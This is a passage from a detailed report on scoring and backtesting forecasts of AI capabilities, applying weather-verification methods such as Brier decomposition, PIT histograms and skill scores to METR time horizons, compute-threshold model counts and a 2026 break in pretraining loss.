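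A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who only matches the reference has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. For scores where 0 is perfect, such as the Brier score and the CRPS, skill equals 1 − score/reference score.

The skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86, against always forecasting "no tornado". It is 0.36 against calling 100 tornadoes at random, which would be right about 2,656 times on average. Both scores penalize a missed tornado and a false alarm equally. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley raised a false alarm (2.6%) from the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (54.9%), which gives 0.52. Finley's forecasts were clearly informative, since tornadoes followed 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and fewer than 1% of the others.

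In 1889, H. H. Clayton argued that a forecast is valuable only if it beats what anyone could predict from well-known facts about the local climate. Meteorologists still follow this principle, usually by comparing a forecast with persistence (no change from the latest observation) or climatology (the long-term average). The Joint Working Group advises that random chance is usually not the best comparison.

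### Reference forecasts for AI capability

AI time horizons have no stable long-term average, but a forecaster can extrapolate their growth. Suppose the best horizon is 4 hours in January, a forecaster predicts 24 hours for the following January, and the outcome is 32 hours. The forecast was too low by 0.42 doublings. The table compares this error with three references.

| Reference forecast | Prediction | Error in doublings | Forecaster's skill |
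|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 hours | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| Long-run trend, doubling every 6 months | 16 hours | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Last year's rate, doubling every 4.5 months | 25 hours | 0.33 | −0.25 |

The forecaster looks excellent compared with a "no change" baseline, but so would anyone who knew that horizons were growing. Extending last year's growth rate would have been more accurate than the forecaster's method.

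"No change" is a reasonable reference forecast for the doubling time itself. A forecaster who predicts that progress will speed up or slow down should have to beat the assumption that it will continue at the same pace. "No change" also suits questions about the next few weeks, since most thresholds are not crossed in that time.

Last year's growth rate quickly reflects a real change in pace but is noisy. If each measured horizon typically has an independent error of half a doubling, the growth between two of them has an error of 0.7 doublings. A rate fitted over several years is steadier but lags when progress accelerates. A company should report its forecasting skill against both, and readers should give more weight to the lower of the two scores. Both reference forecasts should use only the data and test version available on the day of the forecast. For example, when METR moved to version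 1.1 of its time horizons, the estimated doubling time shortened enough to shift a one-year trend forecast by almost 0.6 doublings.

A reference forecast also needs a predictive distribution if it is to be compared with forecasts that include one. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, made one for wind speeds two hours ahead at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest by adding each of the 19 most recent errors of a no-change forecast to the latest wind speed. Over 5,136 forecasts, the resulting 90% intervals contained 89.2% of the outcomes. Someone forecasting AI capabilities could similarly extrapolate a trend and add the errors that past extrapolations made over the same length of time. With only a handful of past errors, the tails of the distribution would be little better than guesses.

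Pooling questions with different base rates can also inflate measured skill. Suppose models cross 90% of one kind of threshold within a year and 10% of another, and a forecaster with equal numbers of each forecasts 90% for the first kind and 10% for the second. The expected Brier score is 0.09. A reference forecast of 50% for every question scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.64, but the skill is zero when measured against each group's own rate. The Joint Working Group warns that pooling unlike cases can exaggerate skill in this way. Calculating a separate reference for each group avoids the problem.

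### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

= (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The judge groups the *N* forecasts by their stated probability. Group *k* has *n*ₖ forecasts with a stated probability of *p*ₖ, and the event happened in a share *o*ₖ of them. Across all *N* forecasts, the event happened in a share *o*. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed shares. Discrimination, which meteorologists call resolution, measures how much the observed shares differ between groups. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster who answered the same questions.

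Suppose a forecaster gives 40 probabilities that a model will cross some threshold within a year, and models cross 16 of the thresholds.

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Crossings | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 (20%) | 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 | 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 (50%) | 10 × 0² = 0 | 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 (70%) | 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 | 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 |
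| Total | 40 | 16 (40%) | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Dividing the totals by 40 gives a calibration error of 0.015 and a discrimination of 0.045. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.015 − 0.045 + 0.24 = 0.21. Someone who stated 40% every time would have had perfect calibration, no discrimination and a score of 0.24. The forecaster's skill over that reference is 1 − 0.21/0.24, or 0.125.

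However, nobody could have known the 40% in advance. If models had crossed 20% of similar thresholds in earlier years, a reference forecast of 20% would have scored 0.28, and the forecaster's skill would have been 0.25. Clayton made the same objection to Gilbert's measure, which used the tornado frequency from the period being tested. The earlier rate is a fairer reference because it gives the forecaster credit for seeing that crossings would become more common.

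Separating calibration from discrimination is useful because faults in each need different remedies. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can repair calibration afterwards but cannot add discrimination. For example, Finley's forecasts, read as certainties, did worse than always forecasting "no tornado". If readers had taken "tornado" to mean a 28% chance and "no tornado" a 0.85% chance, the same forecasts would have had a skill of 0.14 over the base rate. That gain comes entirely from Finley's ability to tell dangerous days from safe ones.

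In the invented example, replacing 10% with 20% and 90% with 70% would lower the Brier score to 0.195. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated these 40 probabilities would show an average calibration error of 0.011, so chance may account for most of the measured 0.015. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the general point that a score recalculated this way, like the 0.195 here, overstates how much recalibration will help.

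### Reliability diagrams and PIT histograms

A reliability diagram plots the observed share of events against the stated probability. If forecasts are well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. In the 40 invented forecasts, events given a 10% chance happened 20% of the time, those given 50% happened 50% of the time, and those given 90% happened 70% of the time. These points form a line flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence because unlikely events happened more often than forecast and likely events less often. The diagram should also show the number of forecasts behind each point. According to its *Technical User Guide*, Britain's Met Office includes reliability and sharpness diagrams among its checks on seasonal forecasts, which follow a WMO standard.

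The usual check on a full predictive distribution is the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT value is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. Under Cotra's January forecast, which had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40, an outcome of 27 hours would have a PIT value of roughly 0.57. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a histogram of many PIT values will be flat, with a tenth of the values between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Weather services often run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions, and they make an equivalent histogram by ranking each observation among the runs.

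| Forecasts | Reliability diagram | PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Flatter than the diagonal | U-shaped, with too many outcomes at both ends |
| Underconfident | Steeper than the diagonal | Humped, with too many outcomes in the middle |
| Too low | Above the diagonal | Outcomes pile up near 1 |
| Too high | Below the diagonal | Outcomes pile up near 0 |

According to *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), a U shape can come from forecasts that are too high in some situations and too low in others, as well as from intervals that are too narrow. A forecaster who underestimated hacking ability and overestimated robotics would produce a U shape even with intervals of a sensible width, so widening them would be the wrong correction.

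Measurement errors, which are large in AI, also distort the histogram. Suppose a forecaster's well-calibrated 80% interval for the true time horizon extends half a doubling either side of the median. If METR's measurement has a 95% interval from half to double the true value, the measured horizon will fall inside the forecaster's interval only about 56% of the time, and the forecaster will look overconfident. Forecasters should therefore predict the published figure, as resolution criteria usually require anyway, and widen their intervals to allow for its likely error.

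### Sharpness subject to calibration

Poor forecasts can also produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. An ideal forecaster knew the predictable part. A second forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes and gave it as the forecast every time. A third chose at random among three faulty forecasts, one too high, one too low and one too wide. All three had nearly flat PIT histograms.

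| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Mix of three faulty forecasts | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

Gneiting and colleagues concluded that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest (narrowest) distributions that are still well calibrated. Anyone can narrow an interval, so sharpness has no value without calibration. A well-calibrated forecast can also be too wide to be useful. A range like "2027 to 2040" might never be wrong, but it would hardly help a regulator decide when safeguards are due.

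The principle is partly a conjecture. Gneiting and colleagues constructed cases where a forecaster passes the PIT test with distributions that are narrower on average than the ideal forecaster's. These distributions are much like the intervals in the last section that shrank to a point at the worst moments. A judge should therefore also check calibration separately for each kind of forecast, where there are enough forecasts of that kind, and rank forecasters by a proper score, which rewards both calibration and sharpness.

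### Honest, accurate and useful

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster believes (consistency), match what happens (quality), or help people make better decisions (value).

Outsiders cannot directly observe consistency, meaning whether a forecast matches what the forecaster believes, but they can remove reasons for dishonesty, for example by using proper scores. In a passage Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy regarded leaving out uncertainty as an extreme form of inconsistency. If a company's staff think there is a 40% chance of crossing the threshold, but its report says only that it "does not expect" a crossing, the report is inconsistent even if no crossing follows.

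A forecast can also be accurate but of little use. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A forecast that a small, old model will not cross a dangerous threshold next month is similar. Conversely, a forecast that predicts a crossing three months too early may score badly but still be valuable if it leads a company to finish its safeguards in time.

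### Where the weather analogy breaks down

Weather services can test forecasts in great detail because they make so many and soon learn the outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared temperature forecasts with what happened over the world's land areas throughout 2022, and could check calibration even for record heat. Three days ahead, temperatures passed the local 90th percentile 14% more often than the leading European physics-based forecasts predicted, and set heat records 48% more often. A standard statistical correction improved the overall continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by 14% but overcorrected at the extremes, so records happened 28% less often than forecast.

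Governance thresholds also often lie in the upper tail of a forecast, so the result is a reason to distrust a correction based mostly on ordinary outcomes. Far too few thresholds have been crossed for AI forecasters to make the same check.

Seasonal climate forecasts are a closer comparison for AI capability forecasts than daily weather forecasts are. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (Barnston, Li and colleagues, 2010) found modest skill on average worldwide, with large differences between seasons and places. The study had 11 years of forecasts covering most of the globe, but few AI forecasters have published comparable forecasts for even three years.

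A single event can also affect many capability forecasts at once. A new training method could bring forward threshold crossings in hacking, biology and AI research in the same year, and a chip shortage could delay all of them. Suppose the 40 forecasts in the invented example all cover one year, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for clustered tasks, they carry as much information as 40/(1 + 39 × 0.3), or about three, independent forecasts. Adding more thresholds for the same year would barely help, because even an unlimited number would carry no more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent forecasts.

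A changing process is even harder to allow for. Calibration measures how well a forecaster's past probabilities matched the frequency of events, so it is a guide to the future only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Weather forecasters can be tested on similar conditions every winter, whereas models cross a given threshold for the first time only once. Someone whose whole record comes from years of steady exponential growth has not been tested on a slowdown, and Merrill and colleagues' simulated worlds suggest that forecasters who detect growth well can make large errors when it stops.

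The observations are also less dependable. Finley acknowledged that more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. AI testers can also miss a capability if they elicit it poorly. A correct forecast that a model would cross a threshold would then count as a false alarm until someone repeated the test properly.

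Forecasts of AI capabilities can change the outcomes they predict. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold may pause training, as OpenAI did with some of its work in August 2026. If the model then crosses the threshold later than predicted, the forecast looks wrong even though it was reasonable and served its purpose. A forecaster can reduce this problem by stating the probability conditional on training going ahead as planned, but the judge can score that forecast only if training does go ahead that way.

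### What a small record can show

Several of these tools need far more data than capability forecasters have. With ten forecasts, a reliability diagram has only a few in each group, and one unexpected crossing can make forecasts that looked calibrated look overconfident. In the invented example, a forecaster whose 90% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would see seven or fewer crossings out of ten about 7% of the time. Splitting the Brier score relies on the same small groups. PIT histograms also need more data, since Gneiting and colleagues recommend 10 or 20 bars. Formal tests of flatness also assume that cases are independent.

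A cumulative plot of the PIT values works better because it doesn't group them into bars. The judge sorts the values and compares them with evenly spaced ones. Gneiting and colleagues consider this adequate for finding large departures from even spacing in small samples. If all eight of a forecaster's PIT values are above 0.5, the forecasts were probably too low, provided the eight come from different years or at least from different causes.

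Comparing a forecaster with a reference on the same questions is also fairly reliable when there are few forecasts. The judge subtracts one penalty from the other on each question and averages the differences, which cancels some of the effect of an unusually hard year. This average is safer to publish than the skill score, which the Joint Working Group describes as unstable in small samples. For example, if the reference is a trend line that happens to miss by only 0.05 doublings, a forecaster who misses by a respectable 0.4 will have a skill score of −7.

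A single outcome can discredit a very confident forecast. If a forecaster gave a 0.1% chance to a horizon above 64 hours and a sound measurement puts it at 100 hours, the forecaster's method needs revising.

A regulator can measure a forecast's sharpness on the day a company submits it, because measuring sharpness doesn't require outcomes. The regulator can also check basic coherence that day, such as whether the forecast ever gives a higher threshold a better chance of being passed than a lower one. With so few cases, a reader can plot every forecast beside its outcome and compare them by eye. The Joint Working Group recommends this for small sets of forecasts but cautions that people tend to see what they expect.

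When outcomes arrive slowly, weather services can also build a record from hindcasts, in which the current version of a model forecasts past periods. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses hindcasts to judge its forecasts for the coming weeks, according to its *Verification methodology*. AI forecasters can test their trend methods the same way, as long as they exclude information from after each forecast date.

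## Backtesting trend and scaling-law forecasts

To backtest a trend forecast, a forecaster applies the forecasting method to the data that existed at a past date and compares the result with what followed. This can test a method on several years of history in a few days, whereas a new one-year forecast takes a year to produce a single outcome. But the forecaster already knows what happened, and that knowledge can influence the test without anyone noticing.

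### The procedure

1. Start from the decision. If a safeguard takes a year to build, test forecasts made a year ahead.
2. Write down the whole method before running anything: the curve, the period of data it uses, which models count, and how it produces a predictive distribution.
3. Choose past forecast dates at regular intervals, such as the first day of every quarter, so that nobody can skip the awkward ones.
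4. At each date, freeze the data. Use only results that testers had published by then, in the version that was current.
5. Fit the curve and forecast the outcome at the chosen distance.
6. Score the forecast against simple references, measuring time horizons in doublings.
7. Move to the next date, add the new data and repeat. Report every date.

At each step, the forecaster can either keep all the earlier data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest data (a rolling window). A rolling window adapts faster when the pace of progress changes but gives noisier estimates.

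Overlapping forecast periods make a track record look longer than it is. One-year forecasts made every quarter from January 2023 to October 2025 give 12 results but cover less than four years in total. Consecutive forecasts share nine months, so a single surprise can affect up to four results.

### How later knowledge leaks in

Revised data can make a poor forecasting method look accurate. When METR re-estimated its time horizons in January 2026, the figure for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Suppose a forecaster runs a backtest from August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, by fitting an exponential trend to those two models and extending it 15 months to November 2026. The original estimates give a forecast of about 12 hours, and the revised ones give about 30. The longest horizon METR had reported by November 2026 was 27 hours,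 so the method looks accurate only if the backtest uses estimates that didn't exist in August 2025.

| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, current in August 2025 | 6.2 months | 12 hours | 1.1 doublings too low |
| Version 1.1, from January 2026 | 4.9 months | 30 hours | 0.1 doublings too high |

With the revised data the method seems almost perfect, but nobody had those data in August 2025.

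Sorting models by release date causes a similar leak. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The log on METR's results page shows that METR added the model's time horizon on 3 February 2026. A backtest dated 31 December 2025 that includes every model released by then would use a result METR had not yet added.

A capability index can leak future information into a backtest even if the forecaster removes every later model, because those models' results helped determine each benchmark's estimated difficulty. To avoid this, the forecaster has to recalculate the whole index for each forecast date, using only the results available by then. A language model used as a forecaster can also leak future information, because its training data may include the outcomes.

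The hardest leak to remove is choosing the method after seeing the outcome. Suppose eight methods each miss by 0.8 doublings on average and their errors are independent. On any one outcome, the closest of the eight will miss by only about 0.14. If a forecaster tries them all and reports only the best one, its small error is due to luck. It is better to choose the method using outcomes up to a certain date, then test it once on later ones. Dates of trend breaks need the same care. Epoch AI found that its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, but the analysis used data through at least November 2025, so a backtest that starts in the summer of 2024 can't include that break.

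### The doubling time from March 2025 to November 2026

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). The best horizon was then about one hour, and METR estimated that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The table extends that trend and a faster one by 20 months.

| Forecast from March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 | Error against 27 hours |
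|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 4.8 doublings too low |
| Doubling every 7 months | 2^(20/7) = 7 hours | 1.9 doublings too low |
| Doubling every 4 months | 2^(20/4) = 32 hours | 0.2 doublings too high |

Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, so the faster trend was a much better forecast than the seven-month trend. This result depends partly on METR's new tasks. The two forecasts would be equally wrong if the true figure were 15 hours. Fitting a different curve could lower the 27-hour estimate to about 18 hours, which would still favor the faster trend. A cut matching the largest one in METR's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 would lower the estimate to 12 hours and favor the seven-month trend, unless the same check also lowered the one-hour starting point.

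A four-month doubling time would have been hard to justify in March 2025. METR had found that an exponential curve fitted six years of data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, points out that METR's original report noted a possible speed-up, based on six data points. Those could have justified giving the faster pace a substantial probability, perhaps 30%, but hardly adopting it outright.

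CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares new models from 2025 with the seven-month doubling trend. It finds that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached their time horizons one to three months early. This lead of 0.1 to 0.4 doublings is small compared with METR's measurement error. All four models were ahead of the trend, but they were tested on the same tasks, so their results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, while the trend predicted roughly 146 minutes. The estimate was about one doubling ahead, but the lower end of METR's interval, 110 minutes, was below the trend.

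In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods under both versions of its test. A forecaster could have used any of them to project forward from Opus 4.5's result, which METR had posted 11 months before the November update.

| Period fitted | Version 1.0 | Forecast for November | Version 1.1 | Forecast for November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours | 196 days (with version 1.0 figures for the oldest models) | 17 hours |
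| Since 2023 | 165 days | 20 hours | 131 days | 32 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 41 hours | 89 days | 73 hours |

All six forecasts start from the same model but range from 16 to 73 hours. Under both versions, the trend since 2023 came within half a doubling of the 27-hour outcome. The trend since 2024 uses the most recent data, but under version 1.1 its forecast was 1.4 doublings too high. One outcome isn't enough to determine which period is best, but it shows that a shorter window isn't always more accurate.

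Soon afterwards, *METR time horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing. By November, METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, though partly on different tasks.

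According to Naam, the time horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

### Published tests of benchmark forecasts

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a backtest of eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It tested them on four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it fitted every curve to the early data, predicted the later results, then added one observation and repeated the process. Before looking at the results, it chose the error in predictions up to six months ahead as the main test.

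On three of the four measures, the best method was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single line did best. To test how stable the ranking was, Epoch AI removed observations one at a time or in blocks and checked whether a different curve ranked first. Several accelerating curves performed so nearly as well as the best that Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

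This is good evidence that progress sped up, which was Epoch AI's question, but weaker evidence about what a forecaster could have predicted. The backtest for time horizons starts in January 2024 but uses METR's version 1.1 figures from two years later. A forecaster in early 2024 also wouldn't have thought to fit separate lines for reasoning models, because the first ones came out that autumn.

Six months is also too short a test for many policy decisions, because curves that nearly agree at six months can differ enormously later. Suppose horizons are growing by three doublings a year. On a straight line, they gain 1.5 doublings in six months and 4.5 in 18 months. On a hyperbola with the same starting slope that reaches infinity in two years, they gain 2 doublings in six months and 18 in 18 months. The half-doubling gap at six months could be measurement error, but the 13.5-doubling gap at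 18 months is the difference between crossing a threshold next year and crossing it almost immediately.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested a narrower kind of forecast, which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which left more than three-quarters of the table empty. Their method gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights:

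logit(score of model *m* on benchmark *b*) ≈ *u*ₘ₁*v*ᵦ₁ + *u*ₘ₂*v*ᵦ₂

Predicting known scores that had been hidden at random gave a median error of 4.6 percentage points. A harder test, similar to a backtest, involved predicting scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release, plus five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points.

The method needs five scores from the finished model, so it can't predict what models will do next year. It could help a developer estimate, once a model is finished, how it would do on a slow or expensive test. Half the errors are larger than the median error, so a predicted score of 66% is weak evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold of 70%. The researchers also compared 84 combinations of methods on their full table before choosing this one. That table probably included the 27 newer models, which would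 mean the choice of method used some later information.

The study gives each prediction a 90% interval using conformal prediction. In the simplest form of this method, the forecaster sorts the sizes of *n* past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one ranked 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 past errors, this is the 90th smallest. Adding and subtracting that error from a new prediction gives an interval that contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could just as well have come anywhere in the sequence. A model trained in a new way may not meet this condition. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions are less reliable when the table contains few similar models, so the error is likely to be largest for the most novel systems.

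### Scaling laws and what models can do

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it. A common form is:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α

Here *L* is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *C* is training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and *A* and α are constants that developers estimate from smaller models. Predicting a large model's loss from small ones is a kind of backtest across model size instead of time.

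A governance threshold concerns what a model can do, so a forecaster who uses a scaling law to predict loss from compute also has to predict how much compute future models will use and what a given loss means for capability. Each of these steps needs its own test, because errors in two steps can cancel out in one backtest of the whole forecast and add up in the next.

Forecasting capability from pretraining loss has a poor recent record. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years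 later. On METR's revised figures, the time horizon of GPT-5, released between the two, was 61 times GPT-4's. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have predicted almost no progress.

Outsiders have too little data to predict time horizons directly from compute, without predicting loss first. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and none of the seven came out in 2026. A trend fitted to seven points can look smooth, but almost no data is left to test it.

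### Counting models above a compute threshold

Compute forecasts help regulators estimate how many models their rules will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above several compute thresholds. They assumed that AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed projection (3.4) and the historical rate for training (6.3). They assigned 30% to 40% of that compute to training released models and divided this share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. The table shows their medians and 90% intervals for the cumulative count.

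| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

To check the method, Kumar and Manning applied it to 2020 through 2023 and compared the results with the recorded counts. All 24 counts fell inside the 90% intervals, and they call this "considerable evidence" that the intervals for later years will also contain the actual counts. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 through 2023, which included the test years. For example, they based the range they allowed for the largest model's share of each year's compute on the shares observed in those same years.

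The 24 successes are weak evidence for other reasons too. In four cases no model was close to the threshold, and the method could only have predicted zero. Calibrated 90% intervals should also miss about two outcomes in 24, so a perfect result may mean that the intervals were too wide. The tested version also differed slightly from the one used to forecast. The forecast version drew the largest model's share differently for 2025 onwards, to reflect an expectation that more companies would train models at the largest scale.

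Kumar and Manning's check on 2024 comes closer to a real test, since they left that year out of the fit. The method predicted 23 models above 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI's list had 24. But they had set the size of the year's largest model to its recorded value, which a forecaster at the end of 2023 would have had to guess. A cleaner backtest would fit the method to 2017 through 2020, forecast 2021 through 2023 using no data from after 2020, then move forward a year and repeat. With so few years of data, the forecasts would probably have very wide intervals.

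The forecasts for 2025 and later are true forecasts, but the counts needed to score them may not be reliable. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations, in many cases far less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same statement about 10^26 to Kaplan. Costa's sample contains no compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026, so outsiders have little data for correcting their counts.

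Misclassifying a few models could change whether a forecast passes a backtest. If a database listed 13 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026, the count would fall within the forecast interval of 12 to 38. If two of them were Claude models that were actually below the threshold, the true count would be 11 and the forecast would have failed. A backtest cannot reveal this error when the same estimates supply both the history and the outcomes. If outsiders have overestimated recent models more than old ones, the fitted growth is too fast and the observed counts are too high, so the two will agree. Regulators could avoid the problem by counting models from developers' own reports.

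### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If they did, loss would become a governance threshold that companies would need to forecast.

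Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old line would have predicted a fall of 0.017 over the next nine months, but on the new line loss fell by 0.117. A standard scaling law would also have missed the acceleration, because it predicts that yearly falls get smaller when compute grows by a constant factor each year.

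Two lines always fit at least as well as one if the analyst can choose where to join them, so a better fit alone doesn't prove a break. Here the change in slope is very large, but the second line covers less than ten months. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's test set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in tokenizer (the software that splits text into pieces) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came two years too early to explain a break in 2026, but it could have distorted the older slope and therefore the factor of seven.

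The break's cause matters more to a forecaster than its exact size. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefits of two years of research all at once, with computing power to spare. If so, the old slope reflects a stall that OpenAI is now making up for on the new slope, and progress should slow again once it has caught up. If AI is speeding up the research, the fast pace could continue or increase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left an unreleased OpenAI model out of their fit, so that model offers a small test of the new line. Mowshowitz notes that its loss is even lower than GPT-6.2's, which suggests that loss was still falling. Several more models would help distinguish the two explanations.

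The break also did not appear in Epoch AI's capability index or METR's own index, the MCI, both of which continued on trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a research note on 5 December that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output. METR presents this as a hypothesis. Until someone tests it, a forecaster shouldn't infer from loss falling seven times as fast that capabilities are growing seven times as fast.

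### Forecasting when the process can change

A backtest that spans a break in the trend can still show how far each method missed, how many months it took to recover, and whether it beat simple reference forecasts both before and after the break. If the record contains only one or two breaks, that is too few to estimate how often they happen.

Testing each developer's trend separately gives a backtest a few more cases. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in late 2026, breaks down the acceleration in Epoch AI's index by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry's best score tracked one company and then the other, so a trend fitted to the best scores mixes several processes. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same kind of large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, a year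 later. If so, a forecaster who had seen OpenAI's acceleration could have given other companies a substantial chance of a similar one. Separate tests would also suit the EU Code, under which each company forecasts its own models.

Prediction intervals should be based on past forecast errors, because the confidence interval of a fitted trend is far too narrow. In January 2026, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2019 was 162 to 223 days. Extrapolating at those rates from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 gives 7 to 14 hours for November 2026. The reported horizon was 27 hours, about twice the upper figure, because the interval accounts for error in estimating the average past pace but not for a change in that pace.

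Uncertainty ranges need to widen faster over longer forecasts than many methods allow. If errors in successive months were independent, the total error would grow with the square root of the time ahead. If the assumed pace is wrong, the error grows at least in proportion to the time ahead. The seven-month trend was up to 0.4 doublings too low after eight months. Scaling that error by the square root of time gives about 0.7 doublings after 20 months, and scaling it in proportion to time gives about 1.1. The actual error was 1.9, because the pace itself had risen further.

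A small number of past forecasts cannot support high-confidence intervals without extra assumptions. Conformal prediction with *n* past errors can support coverage of at most *n*/(*n* + 1). Four separate years of one-year forecasts can therefore support an 80% interval, with its width set by the largest past error, but a 90% interval needs at least nine years.

A forecaster can instead build the chance of a break in the trend into the forecast. Suppose the best time horizon is 4 hours and doubles every four months, so the forecast for next year is three doublings, or 32 hours. Forecasts made in steady periods have had a standard error of half a doubling. Epoch AI's index accelerated once in about four years, so the forecaster gives a break next year a 25% chance. The forecaster assumes a break would come halfway through the year and be equally likely to double or halve the pace, making the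 year's growth 4.5 or 2.25 doublings.

| Forecast | 80% interval | Chance of passing 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend only | 21 to 50 hours | 2% |
| With a 25% chance of a break | 18 to 72 hours | 12% |

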